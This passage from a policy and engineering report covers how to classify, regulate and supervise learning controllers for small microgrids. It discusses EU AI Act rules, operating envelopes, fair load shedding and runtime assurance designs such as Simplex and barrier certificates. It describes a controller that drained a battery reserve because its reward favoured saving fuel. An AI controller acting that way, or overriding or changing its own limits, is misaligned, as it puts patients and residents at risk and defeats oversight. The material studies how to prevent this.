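The Commission also interprets "safety component" strictly for infrastructure. The system must directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity, for example by detecting dangerous conditions, limiting damage or supervising another safety system. Software used only to inform people, optimise performance or provide cybersecurity does not qualify. Anyone classifying a system should also consider whether a backup would prevent the harm. An operator who installs a reliable fallback controller might therefore take the learning controller out of the high-risk class. This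 would reward a real safety measure but remove the duty to document and test the learning controller.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) are not binding, and their general part acknowledges that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), the Commission extended its consultation on the draft to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year. It had not published one by early December.

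### The Commission's electricity examples

The draft includes examples for each sector, and the Commission repeats them on a public help page. Six of those for electricity are relevant to a microgrid:

| Use of AI | High-risk? | Reason in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras, radar and drone control that guard a site | Yes | Directly protects the infrastructure |
| Detecting anomalies in grid data to support decisions on load distribution, stability or shutdown | Yes | None beyond the description |
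| Warning the control centre of a coming outage | No | One precaution among several, and a person acts on it |
| Detecting anomalies in grid data for a person to check, for example to improve future operation | No | Only informs decisions |
| Forecasting demand to optimise the grid | No | Separate systems handle the core safety functions |
| Forecasting imbalances, for example every 15 minutes | No | No direct link to harm, although an error can affect stability |

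The anomaly detection examples are hard to reconcile. Suppose a vendor sells the example town a model that monitors frequency and battery data and alerts the operator when the island is about to collapse. The model is high-risk under the second example because it supports decisions about grid stability, but exempt under the third because it warns a person of a coming outage.

Timing explains only part of the difference. A tool that helps engineers improve next year's operation is plainly less critical than one that supports tonight's decisions, but the outage warning is also for tonight. The operator's dependence on the model is a better explanation. The model performs a safety function if decisions on stability or shutdown rely on it, whereas it is one precaution among several if the operator has other ways to notice the problem. This explanation would fit the Commission's advice to consider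 backups, but the Commission does not state the distinction, and its high-risk example does not specify whether other safeguards exist.

The draft is also unclear about whether human involvement affects a system's high-risk classification. The general rule is that it has no effect, because classification depends on the system's intended purpose. But two of the exemptions in the table depend partly on a person checking the output or acting on it. A vendor could not safely assume that adding an approval button takes its product out of scope.

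### Three versions of the town's controller

Suppose the example town is in the EU and buys its controller in 2028. Suppose also, for now, that its operator is a designated critical entity.

A version that only forecasts demand is the easiest to classify, because the Commission exempts demand forecasting where separate systems handle the core safety functions. Its classification is less certain if the vendor sells the forecaster as part of a larger package. Under the draft, AI systems whose joint output materially influences a decision count as a single system, so a forecaster that feeds an emergency load-shedding model could share that model's classification.

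A version that schedules the battery is harder to classify. While the town is connected to the main grid, the grid covers any shortfall and a bad schedule only costs money, so scheduling looks like performance optimisation. In island mode, the same schedule determines how long the clinic can run if the generator fails. On the stormy night described earlier, the controller emptied the battery to save $480, and the clinic then lost power.

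This scheduler is arguably high-risk under the Omnibus's third rule, because a wrong decision can endanger patients. The vendor could reply that Annex III covers only systems intended as safety components, and that it intended this one to save fuel. It could also point out that the Commission wants a direct link to physical harm, whereas here the harm also depended on a lightning strike. It might even argue that the controller never failed or malfunctioned, because it did what its reward favoured. The adopted text does not settle whether a well-functioning system with a badly chosen reward has "malfunctioned", which may be the definition's most important gap for learning controllers. The vendor's case would be considerably stronger if the clinic had its own emergency generator.

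Of the three versions, the one that sheds load in an emergency is the most likely to be high-risk. When an islanded town suddenly has too little generation, the controller must cut demand fast enough to prevent a collapse and keep priority loads supplied. Its purpose is to prevent harm, so it fits the first rule, and it resembles several of the draft's safety functions. Its classification is less certain if conventional relays would cut load anyway once the frequency fell too far, because the Commission would treat the relays as a backup. The classification of a controller that only rations power among households during a long outage is also uncertain. The draft aims to prevent danger to life and serious disruption, but its test focuses on physical damage, and losing power for an evening may not count.

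An operator with 500 customers is unlikely to be a designated critical entity. If it is not designated, all three versions fall outside the high-risk class under the Commission's interpretation, including the one that can disconnect the clinic. If a designated national utility took over the microgrid and kept the same software, the load-shedding version would probably become high-risk.

### When the duties start

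The high-risk rules for Annex III apply from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than legislators first planned. One reason for the delay is a shortage of technical standards. A provider that follows an official EU standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of these standards, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). Until the others are published, a vendor has to decide for itself what the Act's accuracy requirement means for a system such as a load-shedding model.

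Under the European Union's amended transition rules, a system already in use before December 2027 is exempt unless its design changes significantly. A controller installed in November 2027 could therefore run for years outside the Act. It would probably need regular retraining because of drift, and it is unclear whether retraining the same network on new data counts as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, so a town that runs its own microgrid would need to find out whether it counts as one.

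### Voluntary guidance

Where no binding rule applies, operators can consult official advice. In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* with the National Security Agency, the FBI, and cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Operational technology is the hardware and software that control physical equipment, such as breakers and pumps.

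The agencies wrote the document for owners and operators of critical infrastructure. It covers conventional machine learning, large language models and AI agents. Its four principles are to understand the risks of AI, consider whether a particular use is justified, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and safe failure. A microgrid operator of any size could use them, for instance when asking a vendor where its product contains AI. The document has no legal force, and nobody inspects operators for compliance with it.

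In Great Britain, the energy regulator Ofgem published guidance on the ethical use of AI in May 2025. It recommends good practice on governance, risk and staff competence for licensed energy companies, technology developers and others in the sector. Ofgem wants AI use to be safe, secure, fair and environmentally sustainable. The guidance creates no new obligations, but Ofgem already enforces licence conditions, and a licensed company that ignored the guidance and then caused an outage might have to explain why. CISA has no comparable authority over a small town's electricity supply.

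Either document could become binding indirectly. A funder could make compliance with the CISA principles a condition of a grant, or a town could write them into its contract with the vendor.

### Rules made for small systems

Nigeria regulates small systems directly. The Nigerian Electricity Regulatory Commission issued regulations for mini-grids (the usual term for rural microgrids in Africa and Asia) in 2016 and replaced them in 2023. The 2023 regulations cover systems with up to 1 MW of generating capacity. An operator that distributes more than 100 kW needs a permit, while smaller operators can choose a simpler registration. The rules deal with tariffs, safety, agreements with the community, and what happens to the operator's investment when the main grid reaches the village.

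The example town, with 2,100 kW of solar and diesel capacity, would be too large for this regime and would need an ordinary licence. A village a third of its size could qualify. The regulations cover the service and the equipment but not the control software, so they would not require anyone to test a learning controller. But they give the regulator a direct relationship with the operator of a very small system, and the regulator could add a testing requirement to the operator's permit. American federal law and the EU's AI Act provide nothing similar at this scale.

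### Should the law cover small microgrids?

The case for narrow coverage is mainly about cost. Suppose that compliance costs an operator €100,000 a year in documentation, testing and legal advice, whatever its size. A utility with 500,000 customers would pay 20 cents per customer, while the example town, with 500 customers, would pay €200. The town might reasonably keep its old rule-based controller, or buy no battery at all, and end up with less reliable power. In the preamble to the Omnibus, legislators admit that compliance has been a heavier burden than they expected, and they extend several concessions for small companies. The potential harm is also smaller, because an outage in one small town is serious locally but doesn't threaten a region.

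The cost per customer depends largely on who has to pay. The AI Act places most of its duties on the provider, and a vendor could test and document one controller for every town that buys it. If it sold that controller to 200 towns like this one, the same €100,000 would come to €1 per customer. Local testing would still cost extra, because each town has its own batteries, loads and weather. Even so, cost is a much better reason to keep operators' duties light than to exempt vendors.

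Size is also a poor measure of how much people depend on a system. A remote village may have one clinic, one generator and no neighbouring grid, while a hospital in a large city usually has its own backup power. The AI Act leaves another gap even for high-risk systems. It requires some organisations to assess such a system's effect on fundamental rights before using it, and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission is consulting on a template for this assessment until 15 January 2027. But critical infrastructure is exempt, so a designated operator could install a load-shedding controller without formally examining whose power it would cut first.

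The strongest objection to narrow coverage is that it exempts fleets of small microgrids that share a vendor's controller. NERC's proposed rules for computing loads start at 50 MW, and the example town is only 1 MW. But 200 such towns with the same vendor's controller could shift demand by 400 MW within five minutes, eight times the threshold. NERC's criteria apply to each site separately, and the Commission's test depends on each user's status, so all 200 microgrids would remain exempt under either approach, even if one software update can make them all fail on the same night. A rule based on the total capacity under a vendor's control would cover such fleets and still exempt a single town with its own controller.

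## How can a regulator set limits without dictating each decision?

The body with authority over a microgrid, whether a state commission, a town council or the utility at the point of connection, can write three kinds of rules. It can prescribe a design, such as a particular type of relay, or an outcome, such as the voltage at a customer's meter. It can also require the operator to identify and manage its own risks, and then check that the operator does so. An operating envelope consists mainly of outcome rules, but it needs some rules of the other two kinds to support them.

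### Design, outcome and management rules

Design rules are the easiest to check because an inspector can see whether a relay is there. They work poorly for the inside of a learning controller, since requiring a certain type or size of neural network would tell a regulator almost nothing about whether the clinic will keep its power. They can also fail to achieve their purpose. *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) gives the example of banning racial variables from AI models, which may not prevent discrimination because a model can pick up the same pattern from postcodes. Design rules are more useful for the simple equipment around the controller, such as a switch that lets a person disconnect it.

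A regulator doesn't need to read the neural network to enforce outcome rules. Coglianese, a law professor, and Crum, a computer scientist, doubt that such fixed rules can work for AI in general, because its uses are too varied for a regulator to list every harmful result. But they make an exception for AI that performs a narrow task inside a larger machine. An AI-assisted braking system, for instance, can reasonably face the same test as any other brakes. A microgrid scheduler is much closer to a braking system than to a chatbot, because it produces only a few numbers and engineers already know many of the physical limits on them.

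The most important outcomes are rare, which makes them hard to regulate directly. If the only rule were to keep the clinic supplied, the example town's controller could empty the battery every evening for years and still comply, until a storm disabled the generator one night and the clinic lost power. A regulator can instead limit a condition that comes before the harm, such as the energy left in the battery, which can be measured every five minutes whether or not there is a storm.

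Management rules require the operator to write a plan for finding risks, follow it, document the results and keep it up to date, usually with some outside auditing. They suit problems that a regulator can't specify in advance, such as the drift that follows when a hundred households buy heat pumps. Coglianese and Crum favour this approach for AI, but the evidence they cite comes from outside AI and electricity: toxic air pollution fell in American states that required prevention plans, and foodborne illness fell after food companies had to plan for safety.

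An operator may also write a plan and not follow it. A regulator overseeing 200 small microgrids would need engineers to tell good plans from bad ones. Even a plan that people follow may depend on a weak safeguard. Coglianese and Crum describe the self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while its human supervisor was allegedly watching television. They suggest that an outside review of the company's plan might have led to more testing at night, which is plausible but impossible to check.

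Coglianese and Crum accept that the three approaches can be combined. For a microgrid, a regulator could sensibly fix limits where physics or safety determines their values, and use management rules to make the operator review those limits as equipment and demand change.

### The rules behind the Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, continental Spain and Portugal lost power in the most severe European blackout in over 20 years. The blackout did not involve AI, but it is relevant here because investigators examined in detail how the rules for generators contributed to it.

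The rules concerned reactive power, which flows back and forth between equipment in an alternating-current network without doing useful work. A generator can supply reactive power to raise the local voltage or absorb it to lower the voltage. Conventional power stations in Spain had to adjust their reactive power as the voltage changed. According to Red Eléctrica, the Spanish grid operator, renewable plants came under a different regulation and normally ran at a fixed power factor, which keeps reactive power in constant proportion to active power.

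Suppose a rule requires a group of solar plants to absorb 20 units of reactive power for every 100 MW they produce. If their output falls by 500 MW, they absorb 100 units less and the voltage rises, even if it is already too high. Every plant could follow the rule exactly and still make the problem worse.

Something similar happened just after 12:32. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, a detailed summary of the final report, describes large renewable plants reducing their output by about 500 MW as voltages climbed. Generators then began to disconnect to protect themselves from high voltage. Each disconnection removed more absorption and raised the voltage further, and the grid lost over 2.5 GW of generation in about 78 seconds. Automatic load shedding operated as designed, but it was designed for a shortage of generation, not a surge in voltage.

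Spain's rule for renewables specified a behaviour rather than the outcome the grid needed, a stable voltage. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) notes that the plants could have helped control the voltage but nobody required them to. The grid operator had already identified the gap and was waiting for regulators to approve a change. In pv Europe's *Insufficient voltage control decisive Iberian blackout*, solar and renewable energy associations went further and argued that the law did not allow renewables to take part. Spain revised the procedure on 12 June 2025, about six weeks after the blackout.

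The rule for conventional power stations was closer to an outcome rule, and it failed too. It required stations to match a reference value for reactive power at least 75% of the time. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing on the investigation from the association of European grid operators, notes that the rule did not specify how stations should respond to rapid changes and had no economic consequence for missing the target. Some stations did not meet the 75% requirement, but even a station that did could have missed the reference value for six hours a day, including the minutes when matching it was most important. A rule that the example town's clinic must have power 99% of the year would have the same flaw, because it would allow a single outage of more than three days.

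Spain had also left very little room between the highest voltage it permitted on the network and the voltage at which generators could disconnect. Its 400 kV network could occasionally run at up to 435 kV, compared with 420 kV in Portugal. Generators only had to stay connected up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age, so some could start to disconnect while the network was still within its permitted range.

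The investigators found many interacting causes, including voltage-lowering equipment that staff had to switch on by hand. Changing the rule for renewables might not have been enough on its own, although the panel's simulations indicate that larger reserves of reactive power control could have stopped the cascade. Enlit reports that the panel wants authorities to check regularly whether their requirements still meet the system's needs. An operating envelope needs the same review, because a limit that suits today's equipment may be wrong in five years.

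### An envelope for the example town

The table gives a possible envelope for the town. The numbers are illustrative, except for the voltage range.

| Item | Limit | Who should set it |
|---|---|---|
| Voltage at customers' meters | 114 to 126 V on a 120 V supply | Regulator, from a national standard |
| Frequency in island mode | 59.5 to 60.5 Hz, apart from brief dips | Operator, with the equipment makers |
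| Exchange at the point of connection | Export no more than 400 kW | Utility |
| Battery reserve | Four hours of supply for priority loads | Regulator sets the hours, operator works out the energy |
| Load shedding | Priority loads last, other groups in rotation | Regulator, after consulting residents |
| Equipment | Generator runs at 180 to 600 kW, for at least an hour per start | Operator, from the manufacturer's data |
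| Actions reserved for people | Changing these limits, re-energising a line after a fault | Regulator and operator together |

The voltage range comes from ANSI C84.1, the American standard for supply voltage, which normally allows 5% either side of nominal. IEEE 1547-2018 requires small power sources, such as solar inverters, to keep operating over a wider voltage range, 88% to 110% of nominal (about 106 to 132 V), and between 58.8 and 61.2 Hz. These limits are easy to mistake for a service standard, but they describe what the equipment must tolerate, not what customers should receive. The inverter range extends 6 V above the service range, which is the kind of margin that Spain lacked.

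A limit can also be too tight for normal operation. With the 0.6% droop described earlier, the frequency of an islanded microgrid falls to 59.64 Hz at full load until secondary control restores it. If the regulator set a minimum of 59.8 Hz with no allowance for brief dips, the town would breach it whenever its sources supplied more than 56% of their combined rating, even though nothing was wrong.

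Equipment limits can compensate for errors in the simulator. For instance, requiring the generator to run for at least an hour each time it starts would prevent the constant starting and stopping described earlier, without retraining.

The list of actions reserved for people should be short, or the operator will go back to approving routine decisions. It should cover dangers that the controller cannot detect, such as a repair crew working on a disconnected line. The controller should not be able to change its own limits. Most of the other limits are numbers that software can check before an action reaches the equipment.

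This division of work lets someone with the relevant knowledge set each limit, but it doesn't remove conflicts of interest. The example town's council pays for the diesel and would also decide how much battery energy to keep in reserve. An outside engineer could review the reserve level once a year at little cost.

### Limits that change during the day

A fixed export limit has to be safe on the worst day of the year, so it is stricter than necessary on most other days. Australian networks have started to replace fixed limits with dynamic operating envelopes. The network company calculates how much power each part of its network can accept and sends every site an updated limit. The regulator now calls these flexible export limits, and Energy Consumers Australia (2022) supported the new name because households need to understand what they are agreeing to.

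South Australia tested the idea on rooftop solar from September 2021 to June 2023. Customers in congested areas could choose an export limit that varied between 1.5 and 10 kW per phase. SA Power Networks' *Flexible Exports for solar PV* (2023) reports that, on average, their limit was 10 kW or the full capacity of their system 99.4% of the time. The company was reporting on its own trial, and the figure will probably fall. In its guide for installers, *Solar Flexible Exports*, the company expects most customers' export capacity to decline gradually as more join, and a small group's to drop significantly.

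The network company sends a household a single power limit, which the household's equipment can meet in any way. The company does not tell the household when to run its dishwasher or charge its battery. If the equipment isn't connected to the internet, the limit drops to the lower bound, usually 1.5 kW and in some places zero. A lost connection therefore costs the customer some income but doesn't endanger the network.

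Other networks are following. Endeavour Energy's *Flexible exports* states that flexible limits become the default for eligible new solar systems on its network, in part of New South Wales, from November 2026. Customers can choose a fixed limit of 1.5 kW instead. An emergency mechanism can reduce both limits as a last resort. IEEFA's *How rapid implementation of flexible exports could maximise rooftop solar* (2024) estimates that slow progress in replacing fixed limits cost Australian households A$35 million in 2023.

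The regulator's role is fairly light. In its *Export limit guidance note* (2024), the Australian Energy Regulator makes network companies responsible for setting the limits and expects them to consult on their method and publish it. The guidance is not binding, but the regulator considers it when assessing the companies' spending plans and may propose turning parts of it into rules if companies don't follow it.

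Suppose the example town's utility replaced its fixed cap of 400 kW with one that was usually 800 kW but fell to 100 kW on mild, sunny days when the whole district was exporting. The town would sell more power over the year, but its controller would have to plan battery use around a changing cap. If it filled the battery by ten in the morning, expecting to export 500 kW at noon, a cap of 100 kW would force it to waste 400 kW of solar power. The utility could reduce the waste by sending a forecast of the next day's limits, but the controller would have to treat that forecast as uncertain.

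Changing limits could also address the danger from fleets. If 200 towns with the same controller all tried to charge at midnight, the utilities could spread the charging over several hours by sending the towns different import limits, without needing to know how the controller worked or why it charged at midnight. Australia has less experience with import limits, and its regulator left them out of its guidance because they needed further analysis.

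### What the battery reserve costs

The example town's priority loads draw 200 kW. To supply them for four hours, the battery must hold

200 kW × 4 h = 800 kWh

which is 40% of its 2,000 kWh capacity. The controller may not let the charge fall below 40% while the reserve is required, and it can use the other 1,200 kWh as it likes.

A limit written in kilowatt-hours is safer than one written as a percentage. In the cold snap described earlier, the battery could deliver only 1,500 kWh, and 40% of that would run the priority loads for three hours. The operator would have to raise the minimum to 53% to run them for the full four hours.

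The rule must also specify when the reserve may be used. If the minimum applied at all times, the battery could not supply the clinic in the emergency the reserve is meant for. The town could lift the limit when both the main grid and the generator are unavailable, and allow only priority loads to draw on the last 800 kWh.

On the stormy summer night described earlier, the reserve would raise the fuel cost from $480 to $800, because the generator would have to supply 800 kWh more. The extra $320 would keep the clinic and the water pump running until four in the morning if lightning disabled the generator at midnight. Covering them until about sunrise, as the cautious plan did, would cost another $160. The choice between a four-hour and a six-hour reserve depends on how long a repair usually takes, which the operator knows better than a regulator.

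The reserve also costs money in connected mode. Suppose electricity costs $0.10 per kWh at night and $0.30 in the evening, and ignore losses. Charging the battery at night and discharging it in the evening saves $400 a day if its full capacity is available, but $240 if 800 kWh is held back. Over a year the difference is $58,400, or about $117 per customer. If the regulator requires the reserve only on the 60 days with the highest storm risk, the cost falls to $9,600, or about $19 per customer.

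A seasonal or weather-based reserve is therefore much cheaper, but somebody other than the controller should decide when it applies. If the controller's own forecast triggered the reserve, a forecast that missed a storm would also leave the microgrid without the reserve during that storm. A warning from the national weather service would be a better trigger.

As the reserve grows, the controller has less to decide. At a minimum charge of 95%, it could use only 100 kWh, enough for six minutes at the battery's full power. In island mode, the generator would have to cover nearly all demand after dark. The regulator would in effect have set the schedule, and the town would be paying for a learning controller that works like a fixed rule.

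Even the 40% limit settles some decisions in advance. In the outage that began at seven on a winter evening, the battery could cover the 300 kW shortfall for over three hours. With the reserve in force, only 200 of its 1,000 kWh are available, enough for 40 minutes, so at 7.40 the controller has to disconnect 300 kW of ordinary load. The regulator has in effect chosen a secure clinic over comfortable homes. That may well be right, but the regulator should work through cases like this one before setting the limit.

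Limits can also contradict one another. If the town added a rule that no household may lose power before ten in the evening, the controller would have no permitted action at 7.40. The envelope therefore needs to specify which limits to relax first. Otherwise the order will depend on how a programmer happened to write the software.

### Who loses power first

At 7.40 that evening, the controller has to choose which 300 kW to disconnect. Suppose the town's 700 kW of ordinary load is on seven switches, each controlling 100 kW. If the reward depends only on how much energy customers go without, disconnecting any three switches gets the same score. The controller's choice may then depend on chance details of its training, and the controller could pick the same three neighbourhoods every time. Over 14 such evenings in a winter, those three would lose power 14 times and the other four never would.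 With rotation, each of the seven would lose power six times.

If an envelope doesn't specify the order of shedding, the controller chooses it. Keeping data on income or ethnicity out of the controller would not prevent unfair treatment, for the reason Coglianese and Crum give about postcodes. Poorer neighbourhoods may have older wiring or more predictable demand, and a controller could learn to favour or disfavour them on that basis. An outcome rule is more reliable. For example, the regulator could require that the number of evenings on which any two neighbourhoods lose power differ by no more than two each winter. Anyone with the switching records could check whether the operator had complied.

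Rotation treats neighbourhoods equally, but equal treatment can mean several things. The Australian Energy Regulator lists six ways to divide export capacity, most of them with a different idea of fairness, and three of these adapt easily to a shortage. Suppose smart switches can limit individual houses, and two houses that want 8 kW and 2 kW have to share 5 kW:

| Rule | House that wants 8 kW gets | House that wants 2 kW gets |
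|---|---|---|
| Cut both by the same percentage | 4 kW | 1 kW |
| Cut both by the same number of kilowatts, as far as possible | 5 kW | 0 kW |
| Give both the same allowance and pass on what one can't use | 3 kW | 2 kW |

The second rule leaves the smaller user without lights, though it sounds even-handed. The third protects basic use, but the larger user may be a family that replaced its oil boiler with a heat pump and has no other heating.

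In Australian trials, giving every customer the same export capacity produced worse results overall than unequal shares, because some customers could not use their share. This is a good argument for unequal export limits, which can increase the total solar power available. The argument is weaker in a shortage, because the total power delivered is fixed as long as unused allowances pass to others. All three rules in the table deliver 5 kW and differ only in who goes without.

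Engineering can't settle that question, so the town council should decide it in public before the winter, using worked examples like these. The council also has to decide who belongs on the priority list. A household that depends on an electric breathing machine has a strong claim, and so does a shop with the town's only cold storage for insulin. But each extra 10 kW of priority load adds 40 kWh to the four-hour reserve, which leaves less energy in the battery for everyone else.

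## How are the limits enforced while the controller runs?

An operating envelope has no effect unless something checks the controller's actions against it. Some limits are simple to check. Software between the controller and the equipment can cut any export command that exceeds the utility's cap. Other limits require looking ahead, because a breach can become unavoidable before it happens. If the example town's battery is at 801 kWh on a winter evening in island mode and the diesel generator is off, no command can both supply the clinic and keep the 800 kWh reserve.

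Runtime assurance is software that checks a running controller's actions and blocks, corrects or replaces those that would breach the envelope. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of safety methods for learned systems, uses the term only for designs that switch to a trusted backup. It uses "shield" for software that rejects or replaces a single command, and "safety filter" for software that changes a command as little as possible.

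### The Simplex design

The classic form of runtime assurance is the Simplex architecture, which control engineers proposed in the 1990s to upgrade control software safely while a plant keeps running. It has three parts. An advanced controller, here the learning controller, normally runs the microgrid, although nobody has proved it safe. A fallback controller is simple enough to prove safe but may perform worse. A decision module receives each action the learning controller proposes and selects which controller acts next.

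Current work still starts from Simplex. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) builds its scheme for operating learning controllers around Simplex, and stresses that the two controllers need not have equivalent functions. The town's fallback only has to keep the microgrid within its limits; it doesn't have to forecast demand or trade power. The safety proof depends only on the fallback and the decision module, so it holds whatever the neural network does, even if the network has drifted or was trained on a bad simulator.

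The decision module has to act before a limit is breached, so it has to distinguish safe states from recoverable ones. A state is safe if the microgrid is within its limits now. It is recoverable if the fallback could take over at that moment and keep the microgrid within its limits from then on. With the battery at 801 kWh and the generator off, the microgrid is in a safe state but not a recoverable one. The module has to switch to the fallback before the learning controller can take the microgrid into such a state.

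### When the town has to switch

The learning controller sets the town's battery every five minutes, and the battery can deliver at most 1,000 kW. The most energy that can leave it before the next decision is

1,000 kW × 5/60 h = 83 kWh

With a floor of 800 kWh, the module has to switch when the charge falls to about 883 kWh. At 880 kWh, one more interval at full power would leave the charge at 797 kWh.

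The 883 kWh threshold covers any unplanned discharge during the interval, because the battery can't exceed its rated power. A module that used the proposed action instead of the worst case could set a lower threshold. Discharging at 300 kW for five minutes takes 25 kWh, so it could allow that action down to 825 kWh. But in island mode the battery's output doesn't always match the schedule. The sudden cloud described earlier would add 250 kW to the output through droop control, and the battery would then discharge 46 kWh over the interval instead of 25 kWh.

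Switching helps only if the fallback can keep the battery from falling below its floor. At the peak load of 1,000 kW, with no sun, the fallback has to run the diesel generator at its full 600 kW and disconnect the other 400 kW, which is half of the town's ordinary load. If it ran the generator but disconnected nothing, the battery would lose 33 kWh every five minutes. In practice, the fallback should disconnect slightly more than 400 kW, because a generator at full output can't respond to a sudden rise in load, leaving the battery to cover it.

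This calculation also assumes that the generator is already running. Suppose it is off and needs ten minutes to reach full power. Even if the fallback disconnects all 800 kW of ordinary load in the meantime, the priority loads take 33 kWh from the battery, so the switching point rises to about 917 kWh. If the charge reading can be wrong by 2% of the battery's capacity, the module needs another 40 kWh of margin, which raises the switching point to 957 kWh.

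### What a barrier certificate proves

The battery reserve is one number with a known maximum rate of fall, so an engineer can find the recoverable states by hand. The voltage of an inverter is much harder, because it depends on currents, phase angles and the other power sources, all of which interact within milliseconds. For such systems engineers can use a barrier certificate, a function h that gives each state x of the system a number. Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, define it by three properties:

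1. h(x) < 0 in every unsafe state.
2. h(x) ≥ 0 in every other state.
3. While the fallback controller is in charge, dh/dt + σ(h(x)) ≥ 0.

Here σ is a function that rises with h and is zero when h is zero.

The guarantee comes from the third property. At the boundary, where h = 0, σ(h) is also zero, so dh/dt can't be negative and h can't fall below zero. A system that starts with h above zero and stays under the fallback's control will therefore never enter an unsafe state, and we can know this without simulating its possible futures.

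For the town's reserve, h can be the energy above the floor, E − 800, where E is the charge in kWh. Its rate of change is the negative of the discharge power. If σ(h) is h per hour, the third property allows the fallback to discharge the battery at up to 83 kW when the charge is 883 kWh, at up to 40 kW when it is 840 kWh, and not at all at 800 kWh. At peak load without sun, the fallback could start by disconnecting 317 kW of load and increase that to 400 kW as the battery approached the floor.

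Damare and colleagues needed a computer search to find certificates for their inverter. They started with a small region of safe states and enlarged it step by step, which produced polynomials with 41 to 92 terms. A search like this may leave out some recoverable states. If it does, the microgrid is still safe, but the module will sometimes switch when it doesn't have to.

### The switching condition in BC-Simplex

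A barrier certificate describes what happens under the fallback. The decision module has to work out something else, which is whether the system will still be recoverable if the learning controller's action u runs for one more control period. Damare and colleagues' design, BC-Simplex, derives the answer from a Taylor expansion of h. If the period has length η, then

h at the end of the period = h + h′η + h″η²/2 + … + h⁽ⁿ⁾ηⁿ/n! + remainder

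where h′, h″ and so on are the time derivatives of h while the equipment carries out u. The module can calculate every term except the remainder. The sum of the calculated terms is ĥ, an estimate of h at the end of the period.

By Taylor's theorem, the remainder is the next derivative, taken at some unknown moment in the period, multiplied by ηⁿ⁺¹/(n+1)!. The moment is unknown, so Damare and colleagues use the largest size that this expression can have anywhere within the equipment's operating bounds, and call it λ. The true value of h at the end of the period is then at least ĥ − λ. The module switches to the fallback if

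ĥ − λ ≤ 0

This bound holds only if the system stays within its operating bounds during the period. Engineers therefore also calculate the most that each variable can rise or fall in one period, and the module switches if any variable is closer to its bound than that. If neither condition is met, the next state is recoverable, and the same argument applies again from there. An earlier method calculated the whole set of states that the system could reach in each period. Evaluating a polynomial takes far less computation, which matters when the module has a few milliseconds.

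In the town, h is E − 800 and h′ is −P, where P is the battery's discharge power. If P is constant, the remainder is zero and ĥ = E − 800 − P/12, because five minutes is a twelfth of an hour. For P = 1,000 kW, ĥ is zero when E is about 883 kWh, the value found earlier.

The 2022 proof has a gap that matters more for slow controllers. It uses ĥ − λ as a lower bound on h throughout the period, but ĥ estimates h only at the end of the period. In principle, h could drop below zero and recover before then. This is unlikely within a few milliseconds, but in five minutes a battery could fall below its minimum charge and recharge, so a module for a scheduler should also check intermediate times.

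### The microgrid experiment

Damare and colleagues tested BC-Simplex on a detailed real-time simulation of a microgrid with solar panels, a battery and a diesel generator. The learning controller regulated the solar inverter's voltage, which had to stay within 3% of 480 V. The fallback was an ordinary droop controller. Each run lasted ten seconds, with a decision every 3.2 milliseconds, so the experiment tested fast voltage control, not scheduling.

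The learning controller was a neural network with four hidden layers of 128 neurons. It trained for about two hours on a million simulated steps. The reward was 100 when the voltage was in a narrow band around its target, and otherwise a penalty that grew with the square of the error. Any action that would trigger the fallback incurred a penalty of 1,000. This penalty trained the network to avoid such actions, but the guarantee did not depend on it.

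To measure how early the module switches, the team replaced the network with a dummy controller that kept raising the voltage. Over 100 runs, the module switched at 492.1 V on average, against a limit of 494.4 V. The switch came about three control periods, or 9 milliseconds, before the voltage would have exceeded the limit.

The team then compared the trained network with the fallback in 100 runs for each of three set-ups, and separately searched 100,000 starting states per set-up for cases in which the network would act dangerously:

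| Set-up | Network's time to reach target voltage | Fallback's time | Dangerous cases found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar, connected to the main grid | 67.5 ms | 102.3 ms | 8 |
| Solar and diesel, island mode | 76.8 ms | 108.8 ms | 6 |
| Solar, diesel and battery, island mode | 81.1 ms | 115.7 ms | 5 |

In the ordinary runs, the network was roughly 30% faster than the fallback and never triggered a switch. In all 19 dangerous cases, the network broke the voltage limit when it ran alone, but the decision module prevented this by switching to the fallback in time. The network regained control after at most 0.06 seconds on average. The team also used the switches to retrain the network while the fallback was in control. With the longer fallback periods, the retrained network handled all the dangerous cases itself, although an operator would then be running an untested network.

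This is good evidence that a decision module can let a well-trained controller run without intervening nearly all the time. The evidence on safety is weaker, because the proof applies to a mathematical model, and the experiment had to show that the model was accurate. The voltages in the model and the simulator differed by at most 0.21%, but the team had based the model on the simulator and did not compare either with a real microgrid.

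The 2022 version also required the battery to stay in one mode, either charging or discharging. A journal version, *A Barrier Certificate-Based Simplex Architecture for Systems With Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2025), removes this restriction. It also works with approximate equations, provided engineers can bound the error. The module again switched only a few control periods before a violation would have occurred.

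A proof that a controller keeps within its limits is also less useful when those limits are loose. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues, 2020), an earlier paper from the same group, tested a design that gives each inverter its own fallback controller and decision module. In a two-second simulation of an islanded microgrid with four inverters, every voltage stayed within its limits, but those limits ran from 60% to 120% of nominal, far wider than the American supply standard allows. The voltage also changed abruptly each time an inverter switched controllers.

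### Checking the backup plan at run time

Classic Simplex requires somebody to prove in advance that the fallback works. This is feasible for a droop controller but difficult for a fallback that has to solve its own optimisation problem, such as which 400 kW to disconnect. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, replaced the advance proof with a check during operation. In each control period:

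1. The learning controller proposes an action.
2. The fallback produces a plan that begins with this action and ends in a condition the system can hold indefinitely.
3. The decision module simulates the plan. If the plan stays within the limits, the module stores it and carries out its first step.
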